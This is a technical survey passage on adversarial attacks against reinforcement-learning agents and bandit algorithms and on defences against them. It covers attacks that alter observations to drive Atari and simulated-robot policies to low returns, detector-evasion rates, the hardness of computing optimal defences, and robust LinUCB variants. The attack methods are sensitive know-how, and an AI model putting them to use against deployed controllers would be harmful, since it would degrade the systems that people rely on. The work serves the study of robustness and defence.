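Qiaoben and colleagues find such attacks in two stages. They first train a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible in the victim's environment. Then, at each step of the attack, they adjust the observation to bring the victim's choice of action as close as possible to that policy's. The first stage determines which actions to induce, and the second solves a familiar problem from image classification, making a network produce a chosen output. Unlike the learned attack, the second stage needs the victim's gradients.

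Neither this planned attack nor the learned attack is reliably stronger on the same four robots. The planned attack cut Hopper's return to 112, compared with 637 for the learned attack, and Walker2d's to −30, compared with 880. On HalfCheetah, the learned attack was stronger, cutting the return to −658, compared with −315. On Ant, the planned attack reached −841 and the learned attack −493, but the learned attack had reached −872 in its inventors' own tests. A tester should therefore try several attacks and keep the lowest return for each robot.

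The first stage of the planned attack ignores the permitted set, so it may choose a harmful policy that needs actions no permitted observation can trigger. Qiaoben and colleagues' guarantee that their attack beats others therefore holds only when the attacker can make the victim follow the harmful policy closely. The attacker's MDP, by contrast, contains only what the attacker can bring about.

Planning improves the attack most in games where there is room for improvement. The one-step attack and the planned attack both used ten gradient steps per image. The scores below are averages over five runs against a policy trained with DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games.

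| Game | No attack | One-step attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 210 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 172 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 211 | 7 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −21 | −21 |

In Pong, −21 is the lowest possible score, and a player who keeps making wrong moves reaches it without any planning by the attacker. Planning also added little against another Space Invaders policy, trained with a different algorithm. Its score fell from 952 to 172 under the one-step attack and to 166 under the planned one.

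Sun and colleagues (2022) divided the attacker's work differently, between a director and an actor. The director learns which way to push the victim's choice of action, and the actor finds an observation that pushes it that way. The director can then plan over a few actions instead of thousands of pixels. McMahan and colleagues note that this keeps the guarantee of finding the worst attack while making some problems easier to solve.

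### An attack that reads its own history

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) models the attack as a sequence, much as Decision Transformer models a policy. A transformer takes in the recent states, the victim's actions and its own earlier changes to the observations, and outputs the next change. It uses windows of the past 5, 10 and 20 steps to capture both short-term and long-term patterns.

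The training data were 40,000 runs in which simpler attacks, including random noise, had altered the victim's observations. To learn from runs of mixed quality, the method estimates the advantage of each change, or how much better it served the attacker than a typical change in the same situation. It replaces each estimate $A$ with $A/(1+\lambda|A|)$, which stays between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, so a few extreme estimates can't dominate. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer produces a change meant to achieve it. This takes about 1.6 milliseconds per image in Pong, compared with 5.3 for the gradient attack.

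The tests covered six Atari games, simulated robots and a football game. The table gives scores in Breakout against policies trained with DQN and with PPO, another standard algorithm. In the black-box tests, the attacker had no access to the victim and prepared each attack on substitute policies.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
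| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| One-step gradient attack | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
| Sun and colleagues | 46 | 66 | 98 | 100 |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | 6 | 34 | 44 | 89 |
| Temporal attack | 7 | 7 | 28 | 20 |

In the white-box tests here, Sun and colleagues' attack did less damage than the one-step attack, so a guarantee about the ideal solution doesn't ensure that training will find it. The temporal attack's clearest lead is in the black-box tests. In Pong, the one-step attack matched the temporal one when it had the victim's gradients, with both bringing the victim's score to near −20. When it was prepared on substitutes, it left the victims with 18 to 20 points, while the temporal attack held them to between −16 and −19. The paper gives two conflicting sets of black-box scores for Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders, so the comparison is unresolved for those games.

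In the football game, gradient attacks often made the player lose control of the ball. The temporal attack, which plans ahead, tended to make the player pass to an opponent, giving the other team a chance to score.

On the simulated Hopper, the attack did more harm when the attacker saw more of its own history. The victim's return was 118 with the three windows and 583 when all of them covered just 5 steps. In theory, history isn't needed for the most harmful attack if the victim has no memory and the attacker sees the full state. History probably makes a good attack easier to learn from recorded data, or supplies details that the current images lack.

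The method's effectiveness also depends on the attacks it learns from. In one test, it trained on Seaquest runs in which random changes had lowered the victim's score by at most half. The resulting attack lowered a DQN policy's score only from 2,385 to 2,326. When the method trained on runs in which a gradient attack had lowered the score by more than 80%, the resulting attack brought the policy's score down to 360.

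The temporal attack's changes were harder to detect than the gradient attack's. Two published detectors were each tested on 1,000 altered images from Pong. They flagged 45% and 35% of the temporal attack's images, compared with 83% and 77% of the gradient attack's. They flagged slightly fewer, 43% and 34%, from an older attack that generates its images with a neural network.

The paper gives no false-alarm rates. Without them a detection rate means little, since a detector that flagged 45% of all images at random would score the same. The detection rates also apply to single images, while an attack usually alters many. If a detector caught each altered image independently with probability 0.35, it would miss all of the first ten only about 1.3% of the time. But if it also flagged 5% of genuine images, it would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of ten-image stretches with no attack.

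## Why the best defence is hard to compute

An attacker who faces a fixed policy without memory can find the worst attack in polynomial time, because the problem is an ordinary MDP. The defender has to choose the policy, which is harder. McMahan and colleagues assume that the attacker will learn which policy the defender chose and respond with the worst attack on it. The defender therefore has to solve

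$$\max_\pi\min_\nu V^{\pi,\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi,\nu}$ is the victim's expected return when it follows policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$. A defence tuned to one known attack may fail against the next. An attacker could even lie about their method to lure the defender into a policy that suits them.

Without an attacker, standard algorithms find the best policy quickly because they choose the best action for each state separately. Under an observation attack, several true states can produce the same observation. The policy must then choose its action the same way in all of them, and a change that improves the result in one state may worsen it in another.

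### Turning a POMDP into a defence problem

McMahan and colleagues prove that computing the best defence is hard by showing that the problem contains every POMDP as a special case. Their construction starts from any POMDP, such as the tiger problem, and has three steps.

1. Make the signal depend on the state alone. If the signals are random, add the latest one to the description of the state. In the tiger problem, "tiger on the left" splits into three states, in which the last report was "left", was "right", or has not yet come. Listening now leads to the "left" version with probability 0.85 and to the "right" version with probability 0.15. The enlarged problem is only polynomially bigger.
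2. Remove the signals. The states, actions, rewards and transitions that remain form an ordinary MDP.
3. Bring the signals back through the attacker. For each state $s$, let the permitted set $B(s)$ contain a single observation, the signal $o(s)$ that the POMDP gives in that state.

The attacker can now only show the victim $o(s)$. The victim receives exactly what an agent in the POMDP would receive, so every policy earns the same return in both problems. An optimal defence is therefore an optimal POMDP policy, and the same holds for near-optimal ones. A fast algorithm for computing defences would also solve POMDPs quickly. Since this attacker can't adapt to anything the victim does, the difficulty comes entirely from the information the victim lacks.

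Most threat models also let the attacker show the true state, which this permitted set may exclude. The argument still holds if $B(s)$ contains both $s$ and $o(s)$, as long as no signal is also the name of a real state. A victim that reacts to a report of $s$ as it would to $o(s)$ earns the POMDP return whatever the attacker does. No defence can guarantee more, because the attacker can always send $o(s)$.

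McMahan and colleagues conclude that for any $\epsilon>0$, computing an $\epsilon$-approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, even when both sides use only Markovian policies. They rely on *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011), which measures the error as a fraction of the best return, so an approximation with $\epsilon=0.99$ has to earn at least 1% of the best return.

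Even a fixed fraction of the best return in a POMDP is hard to guarantee. Whenever some policy earns more than zero, an algorithm with this guarantee must return one that does. Its output would therefore settle whether such a policy exists, and that question is already NP-complete for memoryless policies. The table shows what Lusena and colleagues report about such algorithms.

| What the policy uses | Length of run | Is a polynomial-time algorithm possible? |
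|---|---|---|
| Current observation | Finite | Not unless P = NP |
| Current observation and time | Finite | Not unless P = NP |
| Full history | Finite | Not unless P = PSPACE |
| Current observation | Infinite | Not unless P = NP |
| Current observation and time | Infinite | No algorithm exists, however slow |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, so P = PSPACE would be even more surprising than P = NP. The last row, which Lusena and colleagues take from Madani and colleagues (1999), applies to undiscounted returns. With discounting, rewards in the distant future hardly count, so a program can approximate the answer by stopping the run after a limited number of steps.

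These results concern deterministic policies, but a victim under observation attack can benefit from acting at random, so the hardness result for defences has a gap. McMahan and colleagues cite a separate proof that finding the exact optimum among randomised memoryless policies is NP-hard, but that proof doesn't cover approximations.

The best defence would be hard to compute even if the victim knew the attack in advance. Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on learned attacks that an attacker's fixed rule for choosing false observations acts as the observation function of a POMDP. The victim has to solve this POMDP to find its best response.

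### When the victim can trust its observations

The defence becomes tractable if the attacker can alter states, actions and rewards but not observations. The victim then always knows the true state, so it can again choose an action for each state separately. For a run with a fixed number of steps, McMahan and colleagues compute the best defence by working backwards from the end. Against an attacker who replaces actions to minimize the victim's return, the calculation for step $h$ is

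$$V_h(s)=\max_a\min_{a^\dagger\in B(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a^\dagger)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a^\dagger)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $B(s,a)$ contains the actions that the attacker may substitute for $a$, and the value after the last step is zero. With 20 steps, 100 cells, five actions and at most five substitutes for each, a computer has to check at most 50,000 combinations.

Random choices don't help the victim of an action attack, because the attacker sees the chosen action before replacing it. In an observation attack, the attacker must choose the false observation before the victim acts, so acting randomly can make the victim harder to exploit.

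For finite runs, the method also works if the attacker has a goal other than minimizing the victim's return, such as making the victim take particular actions. For infinite discounted runs, McMahan and colleagues' result requires an attacker whose only goal is to minimize the victim's return. In that case the victim can also learn the defence from a polynomial number of trials. If the attacker can alter rewards, both results require a finite number of possible rewards.

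McMahan and colleagues tested the defence on the lava grid, where attacks had cut the return of the ordinary best policy from 3 to as little as −160. The victim knows which two regions of the grid are unmonitored, and the algorithm finds a route between them that still earns 3 under the strongest attack. This is the highest possible return in 20 steps, because any route to the opposite corner takes at least 18 moves. The safe route happens to be as short as the unsafe one. Without a gap between the two regions, the victim would have had to weigh a detour against the risk.

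The route also protects the victim from false positions, although the theorem excludes them. The attacker can falsify readings only inside the unmonitored regions, which the victim never enters. A defender who knows where the observations are reliable may therefore find a perfect defence without solving the hard problem.

### No policy is best from every start

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no memoryless policy with this property. Their proof uses the three-state example from the previous section. The victim earns 1 for moving in state 1 and for staying in states 2 and 3, and the attacker can show it any state at any time.

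The attacker cannot influence a policy that ignores the observation and moves with a fixed probability, so its return is easy to calculate. The returns of such policies with $\gamma=0.99$ are as follows.

| Probability of moving | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
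| 1 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

No policy is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as always staying does, and at least 60.7 from state 1. But when the true state is 2, the attacker can show any of the three states, so a policy that earns 100 from there must stay with certainty after every observation. It then earns nothing from state 1.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could avoid this trade-off. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that it can't, using the same three states. Suppose a history-dependent policy earned 100 from states 2 and 3 and more than zero from state 1. If the victim starts in state 1 and the attacker reports the truth, the policy must at some point give moving a positive probability. Suppose this first happens after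 $n$ reports of "state 1", with the victim having stayed every time until then.

Now suppose the victim starts in state 3 and the attacker reports "state 1" $n$ times. The victim has the same history as before, so it stays until the $n$th report and then moves with positive probability. Moving in state 3 earns nothing, so the victim's expected return from state 3 is below 100, which contradicts the assumption. The victim can't use memory to distinguish the two situations because the attacker can make the entire history identical in both.

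The record in this proof contains observations and actions but no rewards. A victim that could see its true rewards would do far better. It could stay once and check its reward. If it earned 1, it is in state 2 or 3 and should keep staying. If it earned nothing, it is in state 1 and should move once and then stay. This policy earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and 99 from state 1. There is still no policy that earns 100 from every starting state, because earning 100 from state 1 requires moving at once, but the remaining loss is only 1. Many deployed controllers receive no reward signal, but they may have some other evidence of how well their actions worked.

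### Solving the game for a known start

The trade-off between starting states disappears once the defender specifies how likely each start is. If the three states are equally likely, always staying is better because it earns 66.7 on average, compared with 63.3 for moving one time in ten. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that for any given starting distribution, some history-dependent policy is best against the worst attack. The highest return the victim can guarantee then equals the lowest return the attacker can hold it to, and this number is the value of the game.

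To compute the best defence, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable game, in which one player sees the true state and the other sees only signals. Horák and colleagues (2023) had built a solver for such games, but it assumes that both players move at once. In an SA-MDP, the attacker chooses a report before the victim acts, so the conversion splits each time step in two. The attacker picks a report from $B(s)$ in the first half, and the victim acts on it in the second. In each half, the other player has only a dummy action.

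Each half-step discounts the future by $\sqrt\gamma$. The reward arrives in the second half, divided by $\sqrt\gamma$, so a reward $r$ in step $t$ contributes

$$(\sqrt\gamma)^{2t+1}\cdot\frac{r}{\sqrt\gamma}=\gamma^t r,$$

which is what it contributed before. Any pair of strategies earns the same return in both games, so a solution to the new game is also a solution to the old one.

The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value for each belief the victim might hold about the true state. It starts from the returns the victim would get if every reward were the lowest or the highest possible. It then plays through the game repeatedly, each time following the branch where the gap between the bounds, weighted by the branch's probability, is largest. At each belief it reaches, it solves a small optimisation problem for the current step and tightens both bounds. It stops when the gap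 at the initial belief is at most $\epsilon$.

The lower bound comes with a policy that guarantees at least that return, and the upper bound comes with an attack that keeps the return at or below it. When the bounds differ by at most $\epsilon$, neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy, so the policy and the attack form an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Both bounds are valid throughout the calculation, so a defender who runs out of time still has a policy with a proved minimum return. The proof assumes that the defender knows the environment, the permitted sets and the starting distribution.

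### A game in which memory helps the attacker

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested the solver on a two-stage game that can also be solved by hand. The victim first goes left or right, and the attacker can't interfere with this choice. Going left leads to state Y or Z with equal probability, and going right leads to X or Y. The attacker then reports a state, and the victim chooses a final action A, B or C.

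| True state | Permitted reports | Best action | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X or Y | A earns 0 | B loses 2 |
| Y | Y or Z | B earns 2 | A or C loses 1 |
| Z | Z or X | C earns 0 | A or B loses 2 |

Without an attacker, the victim earns 2 in state Y and 0 in the others, so it averages 1 whichever way it goes.

An attacker who remembers the first move can make the report worthless. After a left turn they always report Z, and after a right turn they always report Y. The victim then knows only that it is in one of two equally likely states. Its best action is B, which earns 2 half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average of 0. The victim can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing B whatever the report, so the value of the game is 0.

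An attacker without memory can't do this, because state Y can follow either turn. Hiding it requires reporting Z after a left turn and Y after a right turn, but this attacker has only one rule for Y. Their best option is to report each half the time, while always reporting Z in state Z and Y in state X. Suppose the victim went left. A quarter of the time it receives the report Y, which must be true, and earns 2. Otherwise it receives the report Z, which is true two thirds of the time. The best response to that report is C, which loses 1/3 on average. The victim's expected return is therefore

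$$\tfrac14\times2-\tfrac34\times\tfrac13=\tfrac14 .$$

The calculation after a right turn gives the same answer. Kaplowitz and colleagues compare this value of 0.25 for memoryless play with the value of 0 when both sides may use history, and conclude that the victim is worse off against an attacker with memory.

The figure of 0.25, however, is based on the assumption that the attacker settles on a rule first and the victim then responds to it. One response that Kaplowitz and colleagues list is to go left and then treat each report as true. If the attacker could adapt to this policy, they would report Y as Z and Z as X, and the victim would earn −1.5.

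| Who remembers the first move? | Return that the victim can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Only the victim | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 |
| Only the attacker, or neither | 0 |

To guarantee 0.25 against an attacker without memory, the victim turns left or right at random. After a left turn, it chooses B if the report is Y and C otherwise. After a right turn, it chooses B if the report is Z and A otherwise. This works because a report of Z after a right turn can only come from state Y. A victim that forgot which way it turned couldn't infer this.

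Giving memory only to the victim can never lower the return the victim can guarantee, because the victim can ignore the memory. The attacker can also ignore memory, so giving it only to the attacker can never raise that return. If both sides gain memory, the effect on that return depends on whether the victim's ability to spot inconsistent reports outweighs the attacker's ability to adapt the reports to what the victim already knows.

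### Games in which memory helps the victim

In the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, memory helped the victim more. Kaplowitz and colleagues let the victim make 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's default start, a fixed sequence of moves was optimal, so the victim could ignore the screen and false images would have no effect. They therefore used two equally likely starting positions with similar images. The attacker could change an image by a total distance of up to 500, or about 2.7 shades of grey per pixel if spread evenly, which was enough to make one start look like the other.

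| Setting | Victim's expected return |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.857 |
| Attack, both sides use history | 0.817 |
| Attack, neither side uses history | 0.759 |

The victim lost 0.098 to the attack without history and 0.040 with it, so letting both sides use history removed about three fifths of the loss. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute this to the victim's ability to detect manipulation from earlier observations. The solver proved that the value with history lies between 0.8166 and 0.8169, but the value without history comes from an approximate method and has no such bounds. The test also used two starts chosen because they were easy to confuse, so the size of the benefit may differ in other games.

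Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit against a fixed attacker in the small grid where false positions repeatedly steered the victim into a trap. They gave the attacker's rule to a POMDP solver, which produced a policy with only eight memory states. This policy almost cancelled the effect of the attack. But an attacker who knew about the policy could change their rule, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compute how well the policy would do against the changed rule.

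They also tested memory in neural network policies for four simulated robots. When they trained the policies against a learned attacker, those with memory had a higher worst return than those without on every robot. On Walker2d, memory raised it from 2,213 to 3,219. Without that training, memory raised the worst return on Ant from −872 to −513 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from −660 to −886. A network with memory can store evidence of tampering, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for learning to use that evidence.

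### Running times and worst-case hardness

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, and so does the solver's running time. Kaplowitz and colleagues measured the running time on randomly generated games with four actions at each step. They ran the longest games on one core of a laptop processor. The times up to depth 8 are averages over five games.

| Steps | States | Time in seconds | Passes through the game |
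|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | less than 0.01 | 6 |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 | 18,000 |

Kaplowitz and colleagues estimate that adding two steps to a game multiplies the computing time by 20 to 30. Their measurements imply faster growth for longer games, by a factor of about 35 from 6 to 8 steps and 42 from 8 to 10. If the factor stayed at 42, a 12-step game would take about a day, and a 20-step game, the length of a run on the lava grid, would take about 9,000 years. Memory would probably run out first, since the 10-step game already needed 8.6 gigabytes.

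Yet the solver finished the 12-step Freeway game in 2.07 seconds. Many sequences of moves in Freeway lead to situations that behave identically, and the program merged them before solving. This left 5,242 groups of histories, compared with 87,375 in an 8-step random game. The difficulty of a defence problem therefore depends more on how many distinct situations the victim has to tell apart than on the number of steps.

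This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that is always fast can guarantee a nearly optimal defence on every problem. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may still come close to the optimum on many problems. Some POMDPs, like the tiger problem, also need very little memory. Lusena and colleagues mention a maze that an agent can solve optimally with a single bit of memory.

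A defender who can't compute the best policy can still look for a good one by any available method. In a small environment, the defender can then measure that policy's worst case by solving the attacker's MDP. This shows what the policy guarantees, but not how much better another policy might be.

It may also be easier to change the system than to find a better policy for it. Protecting the observations makes the defence computable in polynomial time. Redundant sensors are one way to protect them, although working out which sensors to trust is itself hard in the worst case.

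## Making a bandit algorithm tolerate altered contexts

False records can leave LinUCB with confidence intervals that exclude an article's real reward. Ding and colleagues proposed widening the intervals enough to allow for the worst that an attacker with a given budget could have done.

### Widening the confidence bonus

In this model, each arm has its own feature vector in each round, and all arms share one coefficient vector $\theta$. The vector $\theta$ and every feature vector, true or altered, have length at most 1. The attacker may know everything about the algorithm and alters the feature vectors before the algorithm sees them. The budget $C$ limits the total change over all arms and rounds.

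Let $X_s$ be the true vector of the arm chosen in round $s$, $\tilde X_s$ the recorded one, and $e_s=\tilde X_s-X_s$ the difference. The reward still comes from the true vector, so with noise $\epsilon_s$ it equals

$$X_s^\top\theta+\epsilon_s=\tilde X_s^\top\theta-e_s^\top\theta+\epsilon_s .$$

Ridge regression on the false records then gives an estimate with the error

$$\hat\theta_t-\theta=\tilde V_t^{-1}\Big(\sum_s\tilde X_s\epsilon_s-\lambda\theta-\sum_s\tilde X_s\,e_s^\top\theta\Big),\qquad \tilde V_t=\lambda I+\sum_s\tilde X_s\tilde X_s^\top .$$

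The first two terms come from noise and the ridge penalty, and LinUCB's usual bonus covers them. The attack adds only the third. Since $\theta$ has length at most 1, $e_s^\top\theta$ is no larger than the change to the vector. Altering a vector by 0.1 therefore distorts the estimate no more than an error of 0.1 in the reward would, and these errors add up to at most $C$.

Ding and colleagues use this to show that the attack shifts the prediction for a vector $x$ by at most $\gamma_tC\sqrt{x^\top\tilde V_t^{-1}x}$, where $\gamma_t$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{d\log t}$. The square root already appears in LinUCB's bonus, so the defence only has to increase its multiplier. If $\beta_t$ is the usual multiplier and $C'$ is a budget that the operator believes the attacker can't exceed, the algorithm chooses

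$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\tilde x_{t,a}^\top\hat\theta_t+(\beta_t+\gamma_tC')\sqrt{\tilde x_{t,a}^\top\tilde V_t^{-1}\tilde x_{t,a}} .$$

When false records make an arm look bad, the arm now keeps a bonus large enough for the algorithm to try it again. If $C'$ is close to $C$, regret is at most of order $d(C+1)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof adds a separate term $C$ for rounds in which the false vectors mislead the current choice, which can happen even with a perfect estimate.

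The two-article example used earlier for the scaling attack shows how much regret the defence adds. In that example, the attacker lengthened the shared context by 3 in four of 10,000 rounds. Ding and colleagues would count each change once per article, so $C$ is 24 instead of 12. Adding 24 to the multiplier of 2.36 is enough here, without the factor $\gamma_t$, because each recorded vector is part of $\tilde V_t$ and $\sqrt{\tilde X_s^\top\tilde V_t^{-1}\tilde X_s}$ therefore can't exceed 1. With rewards equal to their averages, the regret is as follows.

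| Multiplier | No attack | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2.36 | 15 | about 3,000 |
| 26.36 | about 590 | about 600 |

The wider bonus almost cancels the effect of the attack, but it makes the algorithm show the worse article about 2,000 times even when all the data are true. An operator who overestimates the budget shows the worse article more often without gaining any extra protection.

### When the budget is unknown

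When the operator can't estimate $C$, Ding and colleagues use a second bandit algorithm, EXP3, to choose it. EXP3 is designed for rewards that an adversary may control. The candidates are 0 and the powers of two up to the largest possible budget. EXP3 picks one at the start of each epoch of $H$ rounds, and LinUCB then starts from scratch with its bonus widened for that candidate. EXP3 uses the reward LinUCB earns during the epoch to evaluate the candidate.

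Restarting discards the attacker's false records along with the true ones. Longer epochs let LinUCB learn more, while shorter ones give EXP3 more attempts. With $H$ of order $d\sqrt T$, the expected regret is at most of order

$$d^{1/2}(C+1)\,T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}C\,T^{1/4}.$$

This bound is weaker because LinUCB has to relearn the coefficients in every epoch. Its bonus must also be large enough in each epoch to cover the attacker's whole budget, since the attacker could use all of it in any one epoch.

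Ding and colleagues tested this algorithm, RobustBandit, on simulated data and on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. They used 20 arms, 10 features, a million rounds and $C=100$. RobustBandit had lower regret than LinUCB, Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm on all three datasets. They label the results as covering attacks on contexts too, but both attacks they describe alter rewards, so the tests are weak evidence that the defence works against altered contexts.

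A variant that never restarts did best in Ding and colleagues' tests, though it has no guarantee. With restarts, an epoch lasted about 22,000 rounds by the paper's formula, so EXP3 had about 45 epochs to choose among 28 candidate budgets. The variant picks a candidate in every round and keeps all its data, which probably explains its advantage.

### How much tampering the bounds allow

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed about 1 per round, so a bound is uninformative once it reaches $T$. With $d=5$ and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a known budget is $5{,}000\,(C+1)$, which reaches a million near $C=200$. The bound for an unknown budget reaches a million near $C=13$.

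For the infected visitor from the threat checklist, $C$ can be as high as 40,000, well above both limits. Five of her 1,000 visits are enough to use up a budget of 200.

Constants make this worse. For rewards of 0 or 1, a ridge penalty of 1 and 95% confidence, the full formula for a known budget reaches a million at $C\approx3.6$. Without the factor $\gamma_t$, which the two-article example also leaves out, it reaches a million at $C\approx40$.

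The regret bound for the widened version of LinUCB stays sublinear even against the attacks of Garcelon and colleagues. The total change these attacks make to the contexts grows only as a power of $\log T$, so the bound grows as a power of $\log T$ times $\sqrt T$, which is slower than $T$. This is consistent with the linear regret that the attacks cause, because they target ordinary LinUCB, which in effect sets $C'=0$.

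The papers also measure the size of an attack differently, so their budgets aren't directly comparable. Garcelon and colleagues measure the change to one context shared by all arms, each of which has its own coefficients. To fit this into Ding and colleagues' model, an analyst has to give each arm a copy of the context in its own block of a longer vector, which multiplies both the size of the attack and the dimension by the number of arms. Garcelon and colleagues' synthetic experiment, with 10 arms and 30 numbers per context, becomes a problem with $d=300$. Over a million rounds, the known-budget bound then gives no useful guarantee once $C$ exceeds about 2.3, and an attacker could exceed that by scaling a single context.

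Telikani and Gandomi use a third measure, the largest change to any one number in a vector, summed over arms. They attack 200 rounds, with ten items and changes of up to 0.3, so the total can reach 600. For a run of 5,000 rounds, RobustBandit's bound is uninformative above $C\approx7$, even with a single feature. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against an attack of this size, and it also assumes linear rewards.

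### Why the rate for corrupted rewards is better

Guarantees against attacks on rewards are much better. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T+dC$ when $C$ is known. The budget adds a term to the uncorrupted regret instead of multiplying it. With $d=5$ and a million rounds, the bound is uninformative only when $C$ exceeds about 199,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

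Their algorithm limits how much any one record can move the estimate. It gives record $s$ the weight

$$w_s=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{X_s^\top\Sigma_s^{-1}X_s}}\right\},$$

where $\Sigma_s$ is the weighted counterpart of $\tilde V_s$. A record gets less weight when its vector points in a direction with little earlier data, where one false reward would do the most harm. The total effect of the attack is then at most $\alpha C$. Choosing $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt d/C$ makes this about as large as the ordinary confidence multiplier, so the bonus no longer has to grow with $C$. The algorithm learns more slowly in the directions where it reduces the weights, and this adds a term of order $dC$.

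No algorithm can do much better. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that on some problems every algorithm has regret of order $dC$, even if it knows $C$. Roughly, if only one of $d$ unrelated arms gives any reward, the attacker can cancel that reward each time the learner tries the arm. The attacker uses none of its budget $C$ when the learner tries the others, so the learner has to try every arm about $C$ times to find the good one.

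Not knowing $C$ does more harm when the attacker sees each choice before altering the reward. In that case, the algorithm of He and colleagues keeps regret of order $d\sqrt T$ for any $C$ up to $\sqrt T$, but its regret may grow in proportion to $T$ when $C$ is larger. They prove that this limit is essentially unavoidable for any algorithm that is close to optimal without an attack.

Two papers from 2026 extend these results, but still only for altered rewards, not altered contexts. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) allows noise with occasional extreme values and recovers the rate $d\sqrt T+dC$ when the noise has finite variance. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) reaches the same rate when an adversary also chooses the true reward coefficients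 in every round. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on Ding and colleagues' bound for altered contexts.

A better bound may nevertheless follow from He and colleagues' theorem. To the algorithm, a false vector with a true reward looks the same as a true vector with a reward error of $-e_s^\top\theta$, which is no larger than the change to the vector. The theorem covers these errors because it lets the attacker base reward errors on the available vectors and the chosen arm, so it limits the regret measured on the false vectors. Ding and colleagues' proof shows that measuring regret on the true vectors instead adds at most $C$, so the total would again be of order $d\sqrt T+dC$. Neither paper draws this conclusion, and it still needs a published proof and tests on altered contexts.

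The regret bound for an unknown budget $C$ might improve too, because an attacker on contexts has to act before the algorithm chooses. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives regret of order $d\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C$ against reward attackers who must also act before the choice, without the learner knowing $C$. According to He and colleagues, combining their own algorithm with a method by Wei and colleagues improves the second term to $dC$.

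Even a perfect estimate of $\theta$ can't remove the dependence on $C$. Suppose that one of 20 articles earns 1 and the others earn nothing. An attacker can use 1 unit of its budget to make the best article's vector identical to the others. The site then has to guess and loses 0.95 on average.

### Random errors

Many contexts are wrong even without an attacker. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) gives the example of a study that helped people stop smoking, in which a model estimated each participant's stress from sensor data. The paper assumes that errors in the context average zero and that the operator knows their variance, perhaps from a pilot study.

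Noise in the observed contexts pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero. If a context is a single number with a mean square of 1 and the error variance is 0.25, ordinary regression turns a true coefficient of 0.5 into about $0.5/1.25=0.4$. Statisticians correct this by subtracting the error variance from the denominator. But a bandit algorithm uses the noisy context to choose actions. If it takes an action only when the reading is high, the readings recorded for that action exceed the true contexts on average, and the correction fails.

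Guo and colleagues solve this by weighting the records according to how likely the algorithm was to take each action. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives an estimator of this kind for a constant error covariance $\Sigma_e$:

$$\hat\theta_a=\Big[\sum_{s:\,a_s=a}\frac{\tilde x_s\tilde x_s^\top-\Sigma_e}{\pi_s(a)}\Big]^{-1}\sum_{s:\,a_s=a}\frac{\tilde x_s r_s}{\pi_s(a)},$$

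where $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability with which the algorithm chose action $a$ in round $s$. The algorithm must therefore choose at random, which LinUCB does not.

Guo and colleagues' method has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, which falls to $\sqrt T$ when every policy, including the one used for comparison, must take each action with some minimum probability. Such bounds can hold only if the errors rarely hide which action is best, because a better estimate of the coefficients doesn't reveal the current context. The correction also doesn't protect against an attacker who pushes every reading in the same direction, since those errors don't average out.

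### False contexts that the system later corrects

*Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context* (Yang and Ren, 2021) studies context errors of at most $\Delta$ per round, which may come from a poor forecast or an attacker. The algorithm learns the true context after each choice, so its records are accurate and only the current choice is at risk. For example, a data centre operator learns the actual workload after allocating machines. Unlike Ding and colleagues' attacker, this one doesn't adapt to the algorithm's earlier decisions.

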